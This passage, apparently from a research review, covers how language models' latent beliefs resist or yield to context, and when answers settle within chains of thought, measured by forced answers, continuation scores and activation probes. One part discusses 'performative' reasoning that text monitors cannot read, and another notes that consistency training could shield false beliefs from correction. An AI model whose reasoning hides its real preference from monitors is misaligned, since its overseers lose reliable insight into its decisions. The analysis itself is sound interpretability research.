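Here p₀ is the share of correct answers to the main question, and p₁ to p_m are the shares for *m* related questions. A model that always answers the main question correctly but scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on four related ones gets about 0.50.

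The score predicted resistance in all four models tested. The researchers compared the top and bottom 35 per cent of facts by score. The models had initially answered almost perfectly on both groups. With a single piece of interference from peers, accuracy was 81 to 88 per cent for the top group and 71 to 77 per cent for the bottom group. But high-scoring facts were also more popular and easier, so the score may partly reflect how often a fact appeared in the training data.

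Reasoning step by step before answering didn't reliably help, and sometimes made the models more likely to give in. Asking them to reconsider in a second turn usually helped. The researchers also trained a model to give the same answer to a question with or without surrounding text. On 100 newly learned facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6 per cent, compared with 33.4 per cent for the best alternative. This training helps a model ignore noise but could make it worse at updating its beliefs, and the researchers warn that someone could use it to protect false beliefs from correction.

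Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, also judge a belief by its relation to other beliefs, but they use probes. They estimate the probability of a belief *b* given each other statement *x* that the model doesn't reject. The stability of *b* is the share of those statements that leave it above a threshold *t*:

γ(b) = (number of *x* with P(b | x) > t) / (number of *x*).

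Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Most statements about other cities are irrelevant to whether Oslo is in Norway, so even 0.88 suggests some unjustified sensitivity to added text in either the models or the probes.

Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability, and challenged the model three times on each. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small, and in 24 combinations the 95 per cent confidence interval included zero. Dies and colleagues point out that a false belief that resisted all counterevidence would be very stable.

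### Truth probes and irrelevant text

Researchers had already seen similar sensitivity in older models. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Llama 2 and OLMo models, and then put other text before each statement. "The children are wet" should become more probable after a sentence about children playing in water. It shouldn't change after an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters. For each statement *h*, they compared the unwanted change with the wanted one:

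error = |p(h after irrelevant text) − p(h)| / |p(h after a relevant sentence) − p(h)|.

An error of 1 means that irrelevant text moved the probe as much as relevant text did. For Llama-2-7B, probes trained on statements without context had average errors between 0.68 and 1.22. Probes trained on statements that followed relevant sentences had lower average errors, between 0.41 and 0.79. Random variation accounts for some of the error, because a change in either direction raises it. But the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" had errors of 0.90 to 1.41, so the problem wasn't only in the probes.

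More recent work suggests one reason a probe trained without context might fail when context is present. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma studied the direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. In four models, the directions with and without context were roughly at right angles in the early layers and converged in the middle layers. A probe trained without context could therefore be measuring the wrong direction in the early layers.

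In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) followed such a direction through whole conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe to separate right from wrong answers to yes/no questions. Their first version began to rate wrong answers as true when the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers. They added opposite-day examples to the training data so that the probe would track facts whether or not the model was reversing its answers.

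They then replayed a scripted conversation in which the model starts by describing the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The improved probe still distinguished right answers from wrong ones on basic science questions, but its ratings reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The model's own answers changed in much the same way. Its accuracy fell from 77.8 per cent to zero on the chakra questions, but only from 99 to 95 per cent on general factual questions.

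The script contained claims rather than evidence, so the change looks like a failure to ignore noise. Lampinen and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the model was playing a role. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the probe's ratings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. If the activations represent what is true for the character the model is playing, the change may be an appropriate response to the text. The probe can't distinguish this from a change in what the model takes to be true. The researchers tested only a few conversations. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter model and slight in a 4-billion-parameter one.

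### Stated beliefs after long discussions and long texts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on a question, gave them a long task and then asked again. After ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7 per cent. The three other models in these debates shifted by 24.4 to 44.4 per cent. Grok 4 shifted by 27.2 per cent on political issues after reading texts of up to 80,000 words, while GPT-5's shift after reading was 13.5 per cent. The researchers chose safety questions where one model agreed to a request and another refused, so the debate figures may be higher than in ordinary use.

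These results bear on latent belief consistency only indirectly, because Geng and colleagues recorded only the models' statements and actions. The discussions and books also contained new arguments, some possibly good, and nobody has worked out how much those arguments should have changed the models' positions. A model that kept every position through ten rounds of good arguments would fail the requirement to update.

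One of their experiments comes closer to testing whether the models had a reason to change. For a smaller set of political questions, the researchers hid up to 200 sentences that were most closely related to each question. With conservative texts, Grok 4's shift was 90 per cent after reading the full versions and 83 to 90 per cent after reading the censored ones. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than its specific information. But a book can make its case in many more than 200 sentences. And when Grok 4 read only the selected sentences, its shift was still 77 to 90 per cent, so the specific information seems to have been nearly enough by itself to produce the full shift.

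Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by the actions models took, including which tools they chose for a task. In the abstract of the November 2025 version, they write that changes in behaviour align with changes in stated beliefs, but in the conclusion they write that the two diverge. The debate results fit the conclusion better. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted more than its behaviour (54.7 against 40.6 per cent), and Claude 4 Sonnet's shifted less (24.9 against 40.0 per cent). Even equal percentages wouldn't show alignment, because a model could change its stated position on some questions and its behaviour on others.

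## When in a chain of thought does the answer settle?

In most experiments so far, someone other than the model chose the text in the context. But a model that reasons before it answers extends its own context. Its latent belief may change with every sentence it writes, or stop changing long before the reasoning ends. To find out which, researchers have to measure the belief at many points along one chain of thought.

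### Forcing an answer after each sentence

Researchers usually do this with forced answers. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, set out the procedure, which they call early answering:

1. Let the model write a complete chain of thought.
2. Split the chain into sentences.
3. Make a copy of the chain that stops after each sentence, and one with no reasoning at all.
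4. At the end of each copy, ask for the answer at once and read the probabilities of the options.
5. Compare each forced answer with the answer the model gives after the complete chain.

By this measure, the answer settles at the point from which every forced answer matches the final one.

Lanham and colleagues applied the procedure to a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight multiple-choice tests and 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences. The table shows four of the tests. Its last column gives the approximate share of forced answers that differed from the final answer, averaged over the points where the chain stopped.

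| Test | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | Forced answers that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 |

The model could answer the easy science questions without reasoning, so reasoning had little to change. On the algebra problems, the complete chain changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and answers forced partway through seldom matched the final one until its last two sentences. On the logic questions, reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so an answer that settles late isn't necessarily more accurate.

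Answers to arithmetic word problems also tend to settle late. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) forced two small Qwen 2.5 models to answer after each reasoning step. Accuracy was 14 per cent after the second step, 27 per cent after the third and 56 per cent after the complete chain. Of the problems the models eventually got right, they could answer fewer than 4 per cent correctly after the first step.

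Models trained to reason at length can settle much earlier. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced models in the Qwen3 family to give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in only 32 per cent of cases, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. The 32 per cent is an average over quite different tasks. The model almost never changed its answer when it had to select a software tool, but it did so in about half the cases on multiple-choice questions.

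The multiple-choice figure leaves out brief changes because Datta and colleagues treat them as noise, counting a change only if the new answer lasts for several sentences in a row. About three times per chain, the forced answer switched to another option and back within a few sentences.

### The question can create the answer

Some of the brief flips may come from the interruption itself. Forcing an answer means adding text, such as Lanham and colleagues' question, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" This extends the context as any other text would, and the model's reply shows which answer it favours after reading the addition.

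Suppose a problem requires a model to multiply 17 by 24 and then subtract 8. If researchers interrupt the model just after it writes "17 × 24 = 408" and force it to answer, it may give 408 because that is the latest number in the text. Without the interruption, it would have gone on to subtract 8 and answer 400. The forced answers would show a change from 408 to 400, although the model may never have favoured 408 as its answer.

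Interrupting a model halfway through its reasoning can also cause the opposite error, making an answer seem to have settled earlier than it did. If the question is easy, the model may work out the answer only when interrupted. A model with no preference must also give an answer, just as the models in the guessing games had to give an index whether or not they had chosen a target.

### Scoring an answer without writing it

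Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, leave the model's text as it is and calculate how likely the model is, at each point, to continue with each complete answer. For a continuation *y* made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens:

S(y | c) = Σ log P(y_t | c, y₁, …, y_{t−1}).

If an answer has several acceptable wordings, they add up the probabilities of the wordings before taking the logarithm. For a yes-or-no question, they then subtract one score from the other:

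δ = S(yes | c) − S(no | c).

This number, δ, is the log-odds of yes against no. It determines the latent belief, since the probability of yes is 1 / (1 + e^(−δ)). A δ of 0 means the two answers are equally likely, and a δ of 2 means the probability of yes is about 88 per cent.

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.0006 to "Verdict: yes" as the next piece of text, and 0.0002 to "Verdict: no". The model is about to write something else, but δ is log 3, or about 1.1, so the belief in yes is 0.75.

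This method doesn't escape the problem of interruption as fully as it seems to. Both continuations begin with "Verdict:", and the probability of that opening cancels out of the ratio:

P("Verdict: yes" | c) / P("Verdict: no" | c) = P("yes" | c, "Verdict:") / P("no" | c, "Verdict:").

When the answers share their opening words, δ is exactly what a researcher would get by inserting those words and forcing an answer. The advantages are that the model was going to write the inserted words anyway, and that δ shows how strongly the model favours an answer. Zhang and colleagues say that δ depends on the chosen wording and isn't a belief independent of it. When they scored only "yes" and "no" instead, the leading answer was the same in 89 to 100 per cent of the positions they checked, depending on the task.

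### Onset, commitment time and lead

Zhang and colleagues use δ to define when a model commits to an answer:

- The answer onset is the first token at which a program reading the response can identify the answer.
- The commitment time is the earliest token before the onset at which the eventual answer leads, |δ| is at least a threshold γ, and the eventual answer stays ahead until the onset.
- The lead is the number of tokens from the commitment time to the onset.

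In the following example, γ is 2, the final answer is yes and the onset is at token 6.

| Token | δ | Probability of yes | Committed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.60 | No: below the threshold, and the lead changes at token 2 |
| 2 | −1.1 | 0.25 | No: the model favours no |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.91 | Yes: above the threshold, and yes stays ahead |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.94 | Yes |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.97 | Yes |

The commitment time is token 3, and the lead is 6 − 3 = 3 tokens. The threshold applies only at the commitment time, so if δ fell to 0.5 at token 5, the lead would still be 3. If δ fell to −0.5 there, there would be no commitment before the onset.

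Zhang and colleagues generated their responses greedily, always taking the most likely token. A simpler method, letting the model continue from each token by the same rule and recording its answer, would therefore reproduce the original response every time. The answer would appear fixed from the first token, even in the example above, where the model favoured "no" at token 2. Repeated random sampling avoids this, but it measures which answer the model will reach, which may differ from the one it favours at that token.

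### Leads in short templates

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on simple arithmetic. In three versions of the task, the model judged whether the sum of four numbers was even, and in another it judged which of two sums was larger. Each response followed a fixed template that ended with the verdict. The table gives the average onset and lead in tokens for the main experiment, and the average lead for a second run with stricter templates.

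| Task | Onset | Lead | Lead with stricter templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd, original wording | 43.1 | 17.4 | 3.5 |
| Even or odd, different wording | 53.8 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| Even or odd, answering "affirmative" or "negative" | 41.3 | 17.2 | 4.2 |
| Which sum is larger | 36.6 | 31.1 | 13.7 |

The model therefore committed before it gave its verdict in both runs, but the length of this lead depended heavily on the template. A minority of long leads partly raised the averages in the main run, since the medians for the even-or-odd tasks were only 9 or 10 tokens. The average leads stayed between 14 and 21 tokens when Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold from 2 to 8. Three other small models also had positive leads.

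The shortest leads mean very little. In the original even-or-odd template, the model writes "parity = even" or "parity = odd" on the line before its verdict. A person can read the answer from that line, but the program doesn't detect the onset until the verdict. A lead of three or four tokens may therefore reflect only the answer the model has just written. Longer leads probably reach back to the lines with the sums, where the answer is not yet written but is easy to work out.

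Just before the verdict, the leading answer always matched the one the model then wrote. Greedy decoding nearly guarantees this, because it always picks the most probable token. The model's 10 wrong answers in 64 comparisons are more informative, because it had committed to eight of them before the verdict, by an average of 18.6 tokens. So δ tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is true.

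Zhang and colleagues also tried to change δ by steering the model's activations at one layer. At the strongest setting, δ moved in the intended direction in 68 per cent of cases, but by only 0.115 on average. The model's average margin was about 2.58, more than twenty times as large, so the leading answer changed in only 1.6 per cent of cases. In a small test, none of the final answers changed. We can't tell from such weak steering whether a larger change in δ would alter the answer.

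### Visible only in hindsight

This definition of commitment can be applied only after the model has finished writing, because it depends on the final answer and on what happens to δ before the onset. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that uses only the text so far. It stops as soon as |δ| reaches 2 and the same answer has led at the last three tokens, or at every token so far if there have been fewer than three.

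The rule stopped almost immediately. On the even-or-odd tasks, the answer it picked matched the model's final answer in only 51 to 52 per cent of responses, which is about chance. So the model can give an answer a probability of 88 per cent or more before doing any of the arithmetic, and then give a different final answer.

On the comparison task, the early preference matched the verdict 95 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is easier to guess which sum is larger than whether a sum is even. Ten verdicts were wrong, but the early preference differed from the verdict in only three responses, so the model must have favoured at least seven of the wrong answers almost from the start.

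Better rules are possible for these templates. In the stricter run, Zhang and colleagues used some of the responses to choose a rule for each task, then tested it on the rest. The chosen rules applied only after the model had completed between 35 and 75 per cent of the template, and they predicted 90 to 100 per cent of the verdicts. But using such rules requires knowing how long the response will be, which is rarely possible when a model reasons freely.

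### A sudden jump in long reasoning

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked at much longer chains, some thousands of tokens long. They tested three open models that reason before answering: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B. The questions were competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond).

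They cut each chain after every sentence, closed the reasoning with the model's own end-of-thinking marker, and added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded the forced answer and the model's confidence *p*, the probability of the answer's first token. The original chains were generated with random sampling and the added words were new, so the forced answers do not simply replay the original text, as a greedy continuation would.

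Scalena and colleagues sort the points along a chain into three stages. The threshold is halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence after the full chain. If those are 0.2 and 1.0, for example, the threshold is 0.6. Below it, the model has no guess. Above it, the model has either a passing guess, which differs from its final answer, or the final answer itself. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

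i* = arg max (p_i − p_{i−1}).

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the answer tended to emerge suddenly. The largest rise in confidence in a chain was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, and confidence was mostly near either its starting level or its final level. The size of the rise is better evidence of a sudden change than the existence of a boundary, because every chain has a largest rise and therefore a boundary.

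Many chains went through one or more passing guesses before the final answer. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains averaged 688 tokens when they included a passing guess, compared with 306 when they went straight to the final answer. Different chains for the same problem often contained the same passing guesses, which suggests that the guesses were real attempts at the problem rather than noise.

The boundary's position varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent. After the boundary, models kept writing "wait" and "but" about as often as before.

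These positions describe only chains in which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues left out a chain if the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, or if the full chain raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The results therefore exclude answers that were right from the start, which Datta and colleagues found to be common, and include only chains in which confidence rises substantially at some point.

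The definition of *p* is also ambiguous. The main text defines it as the confidence in whichever answer leads at that point, while an appendix treats it as the probability of the final answer. Under the first definition, the largest rise in *p* could be for an answer the model later abandons.

### Do the later sentences change anything?

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the sentences after the boundary leave the probability of the final answer essentially unchanged. For all chains, however, they report only that confidence stayed above the halfway threshold, which is a somewhat weaker result. If the threshold were 0.6, confidence could fall from 1.0 to 0.7 and recover, and the chain would still pass this test.

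They also changed some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 by 1 to 5. In one condition they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. In the other they removed everything after the boundary and changed numbers before it. The table shows how often the model still gave its original answer.

| Share of numbers altered | Altered before the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
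|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier numbers clearly matter more, but the comparison is uneven. When the researchers altered the later numbers, the model could still read a correct solution in the earlier part. It had no later text in which to correct the error when they altered the earlier numbers. Altering half the later numbers still changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, so errors in the later text can affect the answer.

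Scalena and colleagues caution that the later sentences may serve other purposes, such as adjusting the model's confidence or helping with later questions, so the experiment does not show that they are useless when left alone. They also acknowledge that adding words to force an answer is "itself a soft intervention".

### What does stopping early cost?

Once the answer has settled, software could stop the reasoning and save the remaining tokens. Finding that point by forcing an answer after every sentence would be slow, so Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise it from the model's activations. The software stops the reasoning once the probe has predicted the final answer at a set number of consecutive sentences.

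According to the paper's abstract, this shortens reasoning by up to 55 per cent with a negligible effect on performance. The 55 per cent is the highest median saving in a table that doesn't report accuracy, and the conclusion gives a maximum of 35 per cent. The results that do include accuracy show a more noticeable drop. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b was right 80 per cent of the time with full reasoning. Stopping at the probe's first signal saved 39 per cent of the tokens but lowered accuracy to about 71 per cent, which is 89 per cent of the full-reasoning accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26 per cent of the tokens and kept 98 per cent of the full-reasoning accuracy.

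The probe was trained only on MATH-500, and its results on other tests varied. It did worst on the logic puzzles, where it saved only 6 per cent of the tokens and accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent. The probe still did better than stopping every chain at the same fraction of its length.

Stopping exactly at the boundary should lose almost no accuracy, because the model already gives its final answer there. Accuracy is lost mainly because the boundary is hard to recognise before the chain is complete, which is the problem Zhang and colleagues had with their simple rule.

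Other stopping rules have had mixed results. Datta and colleagues saved about 500 tokens per question with a 2 per cent drop in accuracy. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, treated an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed. Returning that answer lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points, so four matching answers were evidently not enough to show that the reasoning had finished. Ending the model's thinking at the same point and letting it write a reply lowered accuracy by only 3.9 points, probably because the model could still do some work while writing.

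Vitenko also made the same small model answer just before paragraphs that opened with a sign of doubt, such as "Wait". The answer was already right before 42.6 per cent of these paragraphs, and the check then left it unchanged 97 per cent of the time, so most checks of a correct answer were unnecessary. But before the rest the answer was not yet right, and a rule that ended the reasoning there would have removed any chance of correcting it.

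### Two meanings of "settled"

Zhang and colleagues call an answer settled if it stays ahead until the model states it. Scalena and colleagues look for the largest single rise in confidence. The two definitions can give different moments in the same chain. Suppose the model eventually answers yes, and the probability of yes changes as follows.

| Sentences read | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
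| Probability of yes | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The largest rise comes with the first sentence, so that is the commitment boundary. But "no" leads again after the second sentence, so Zhang and colleagues would put the commitment time at the third. Such chains seem to be rare in the long-reasoning experiments, since confidence there never fell below the threshold after the boundary.

The numbers are also hard to compare, because a template forces the model to fill in the remaining lines regardless of its confidence, while a reasoning model could stop but continues. In the main templates, 37 to 42 per cent of the tokens in the even-or-odd responses came after the commitment time, as did about 85 per cent in the comparisons. These shares are similar to those for long reasoning, where 32 to 87 per cent of the tokens came after the boundary.

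The two experiments also differ in whether they are limited to text written before the answer. Zhang and colleagues look only at text before the stated verdict, though the line just above it may reveal the answer. The commitment boundary has no such restriction, so the sentence that produces the sudden jump could be "So the answer is 70", followed by a long check. In that case the model has settled on an answer by writing it down, and the jump is no evidence of a preference it held beforehand.

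Both definitions also cover only the text that the model writes next. An answer that stays the same through another thousand tokens of the model's reasoning may still change after a remark from outside. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, for example, false claims of error overturned most forced answers but few final ones.

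## Can an unstated answer be read from activations, and does that show a decision?

A probe predicts the model's answer from activations the model produced anyway, so researchers can follow a preference through a chain of thought without disturbing it. Forcing an answer changes the text, and scoring continuations compares texts that the model may never write. But researchers have to train the probe first, and it may learn to predict the answer from something other than the model's preference.

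### How to train and test an answer probe

To build an answer probe, researchers let a model answer many multiple-choice questions and save its activations along the way. They label each activation vector *h* with the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest probe multiplies the vector by a table of adjustable weights W and adds constants *b*, which gives one score per option. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

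p = softmax(Wh + b).

Training adjusts W and *b* until the labelled answers get high probabilities. The language model's own weights don't change.

An activation vector may contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can fit a few hundred training questions by chance. Researchers therefore test it on questions that weren't used in training. All the activations from one question must go in either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the probe could get a test answer right by matching it to a training question. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought*, an online post, describes 50,000 vectors taken from the last 100 tokens of 500 chains of thought, but these count as only 500 independent examples.

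The test accuracy then needs a baseline. With four options, random guessing is right 25 per cent of the time, but if a model answers C 28 per cent of the time, a probe that always predicts C will be right 28 per cent of the time.

A probe could beat the baseline even if the model had not worked out the answer. The text can in principle be recovered from the activations it produced, so a powerful enough probe could recover the question and solve it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for a related problem, which is that a probe can score well by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then assigned every word in the vocabulary a random category and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those categories, which can be learned only by memorising them. A small neural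 network scored 97.3 per cent on the real categories and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its high score on the real ones was weak evidence that the activations encoded grammar. A linear probe, like the one in the formula above, scored 97.2 and 71.2 per cent. The gap between the two scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was 26 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network.

A model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task because it never varied. For one model, a probe could still tell past from present in new sentences 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences varied in tense. Much of the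 information came from the word vectors the models started with. An answer could likewise be readable from a language model's activations without influencing the answer the model gives.

### Early answers to easy questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., ICML 2026) used probes to test whether models keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. It studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions.

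At many points along each chain of thought, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far.
- The model itself gave a forced answer.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the chain so far and predicted the model's choice, or replied "N/A" if the text didn't show one. Its instructions told it not to solve the question itself.

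An attention probe learns which tokens to look at. It gives each token a weight α_i, with the weights summing to 1, and combines the tokens' vectors accordingly. In outline,

p = softmax(W Σ α_i h_i + b), with the sum running over the tokens so far.

Boppana and colleagues trained the probe on chains cut at random points so that it would work at any stage. On held-out MMLU questions, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer 88.0 per cent of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe that read one token at a time was right 31.9 per cent of the time, against a chance level of about 28. The post on belief states reports a similar result for Gemma 3 27B, where the accuracy of single-token linear probes stayed near chance until about the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260. A model that can attend to any earlier token doesn't need to copy its likely answer into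 every later one.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2 per cent. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer. But random labels contain nothing that carries over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would score near chance however powerful it was. Hewitt and Liang's test is more demanding because their random categories recur in the test sentences. Better evidence is that the DeepSeek-R1 probe trained on MMLU scored 67.8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond without retraining.

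On MMLU, both the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could predict the model's choice. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began much lower and rose together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. They measure this by subtracting the slope of the probe's accuracy from the slope of the monitor's. If the probe's accuracy rises from 0.8 to 1.0 over a chain while the monitor's rises from 0.1 to 1.0, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.9, and the difference is 0.7. The table gives the average differences.

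| Model and test | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The results of the two tests differ sharply for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS. Even DeepSeek-R1 seems to have had some early preference on the harder test. According to an appendix, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong about 40 per cent of the time at the start of GPQA-Diamond chains, whereas two independent random guesses would both be wrong 56 per cent of the time.

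Part of the gap on MMLU arises because the monitor was instructed to reply "N/A" while the model was still reviewing the options, and to prefer caution to an early guess. The gap therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed a preference, which is a weaker finding than the word "theatre" suggests. Someone who has a strong hunch and still goes through the options in writing may not be pretending to deliberate.

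The strongest evidence is that the probe and the forced answers agree. On easy questions, the probe can read the final answer early, and the model tends to give that same answer if interrupted. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU responses and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514, the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90 per cent from start to finish. By the probe's measure, the models were committed to their answers throughout those responses.

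### What happens when a model backtracks?

Remarks such as "Wait, let me reconsider" seem to be some evidence that a model is undecided, since they were less common in responses where it was steadily confident. Boppana and colleagues had the monitor mark backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. DeepSeek-R1 produced 0.020 of these turning points per step in the steadily confident responses and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096.

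According to the paper's abstract, turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. That is too strong, because steadily confident responses had about half as many turning points per step as responses with large shifts. A remark like "wait" makes it more likely that the model was undecided, but it is far from proof.

The timing is even less clear. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe's leading probability as at other times, but this was not true on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the turning points sometimes came before the shift, and the results changed with the size of the window. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple pattern linking turning points and probe shifts.

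In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90 per cent for the same answer. In another, the model was asked what a line of Python 3 code would print, and it first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

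### How many tokens can the probe save?

The probe's confidence was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, so software could use it to stop the reasoning and return the probe's answer. Stopping at 95 per cent confidence on MMLU saved 68 per cent of the tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. Stopping at 80 per cent confidence on GPQA-Diamond saved half the tokens and also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. The abstract instead reports savings of up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond "with similar accuracy", but doesn't give the thresholds.

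These savings show that the probe is useful, but they don't show that the model has decided anything, because a probe that combined the model's knowledge into a good guess would save tokens too.

### Answers that appear only at the last step

On some tasks, there may be no answer to read until the model has nearly finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve tasks with a probe they call Tele-Lens. It passes a single activation vector through a small trainable network, then uses the model's own output step to predict the final answer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the tasks. They expected the trained model to plan as far ahead as such a model could.

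In the Parity task, the model reads a string of digits and decides whether a given digit, such as 2, occurs an even or odd number of times. The table shows the average probability the probe assigned to the final answer just after the model had counted each of the last four digits.

| | Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model trained on the tasks | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
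| Qwen3-32B | not given | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |

Even with one digit left to count, the probe did no better than chance. The last digit was already in the question, so the model needed only one more small step, but the probe results gave no sign that it had taken that step in advance. Xu and colleagues call this a myopic horizon, meaning that activations mainly prepare the next step rather than the whole sequence of steps.

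By contrast, on questions that depend on knowledge, drawn from MMLU and a test of commonsense, the probe's accuracy rose near the start of the reasoning. But these early readings were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so Xu and colleagues regard them as a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a hidden plan.

The early signal helped predict which questions needed reasoning. When the probe was very confident within the first five tokens, the software switched Qwen3-32B to answering directly. This happened for 16.2 per cent of commonsense questions, 12.4 per cent of MMLU questions and none of the Parity problems. Overall accuracy fell by 0.03 points, but it could hardly have fallen much because the switch affected just 2.8 per cent of all questions.

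Xu and colleagues also give an example of a misleading probe result. Early activations predicted the length of the chain of thought well for Parity. The chain has to count every digit, so its length follows from the length of the question, and accurate predictions need not be evidence of a plan. The predictions were poor on a task without this shortcut, finding whether two points in a network are connected.

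### The final answer or the next name?

A model that compares several candidate answers has to write their names. Suppose it is about to write "Could it be Oslo?" but will later answer "Prague". Just before "Oslo", the activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe that finds "Oslo" there may have detected only the next word, not a decision about the answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separate the two possibilities by training two probes of the same design on the same activations. One predicts M, the next candidate the model will mention, and the other predicts F, the final answer. Their main test used DecisionDepth, an artificial task in which the model follows rules to choose among several candidates. They kept only responses that ended with the right answer, and took the activations at the token just before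 the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. M and F therefore always differed.

Each probe has its own chance level, or null. A blind guess at F among K candidates succeeds with probability 1/K. M is never the right answer, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would already succeed with probability 1/(K − 1). Han and colleagues therefore use this higher null for M, and define the emission gap as

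Δ = [accuracy for M − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for F − average of 1/K].

The table gives their main results, with the null values in brackets. Logical Deduction is a public set of puzzles. Its results include positions after the model had named the right answer, because there were too few positions before that point.

| Model and task | Next mention | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
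| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
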